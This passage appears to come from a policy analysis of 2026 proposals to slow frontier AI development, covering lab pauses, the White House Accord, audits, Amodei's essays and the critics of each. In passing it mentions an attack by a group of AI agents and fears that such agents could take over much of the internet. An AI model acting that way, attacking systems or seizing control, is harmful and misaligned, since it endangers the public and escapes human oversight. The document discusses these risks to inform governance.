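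These pauses show that a company can stop by itself for a week or two without losing its place among competitors. OpenAI also chose when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for still improvising safeguards when Astra reached the critical level, although the company's rules had promised them before any model reached it. It also reports that staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and advised that stopping it "was not required".

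*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down now, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now thought that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

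Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him in public. Two days later President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Then four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, using the leaders' statements as evidence of an illegal agreement to slow down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, which the race model implies they should do. Amodei had already said that some forms of coordination would need government support.

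The government's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the Accord's four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary and doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

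Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. An auditor who finds a serious problem will be able to report it to the board, but the Accord does not require the company to stop training.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, asks for laws governing how companies develop and use advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises its five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, and submit to independent tests. A government could block unsafe models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. A company would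 wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Anthropic has begun to apply a weaker version of this to itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on improving the next one, and that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The pretraining delay is more convincing because it is at least three times as long.

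### Whose interests the rules serve

Some critics think these proposals are too weak to matter. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver should stop, and took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous abilities. Under Anthropic's own version, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Under the legal version, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to 18 months, which is roughly the time Amodei said he wanted and more than four times what Anthropic's version provides.

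Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one by one. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies would carry on with "a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz adds that evaluators have not had an employee's full access, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Others think the rules would be strong enough but would restrain the wrong people. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, and that Anthropic would profit as new competitors failed. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A similar requirement, at $200 million a year, would shut out nearly every start-up. The article also objects that METR, which Amodei favours as an evaluator,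 has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Trump had the opposite suspicion, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

The charge of self-interest fits some of the rules better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a much larger share of its income, so a fair law would exempt companies that are far from the frontier. A waiting period that applies only to the most advanced models instead holds back the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up, which a cartel would not normally want. But if every leader has to wait, each can keep its position while spending less to defend it.

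Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, accepts most of what Amodei wrote but does not believe Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now promises to make stronger legislation one of his priorities and opposes broad limits on what states can do. Bullock suggests an easy way to test whether Amodei means it. Somebody should write the bill the essay describes, and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it.
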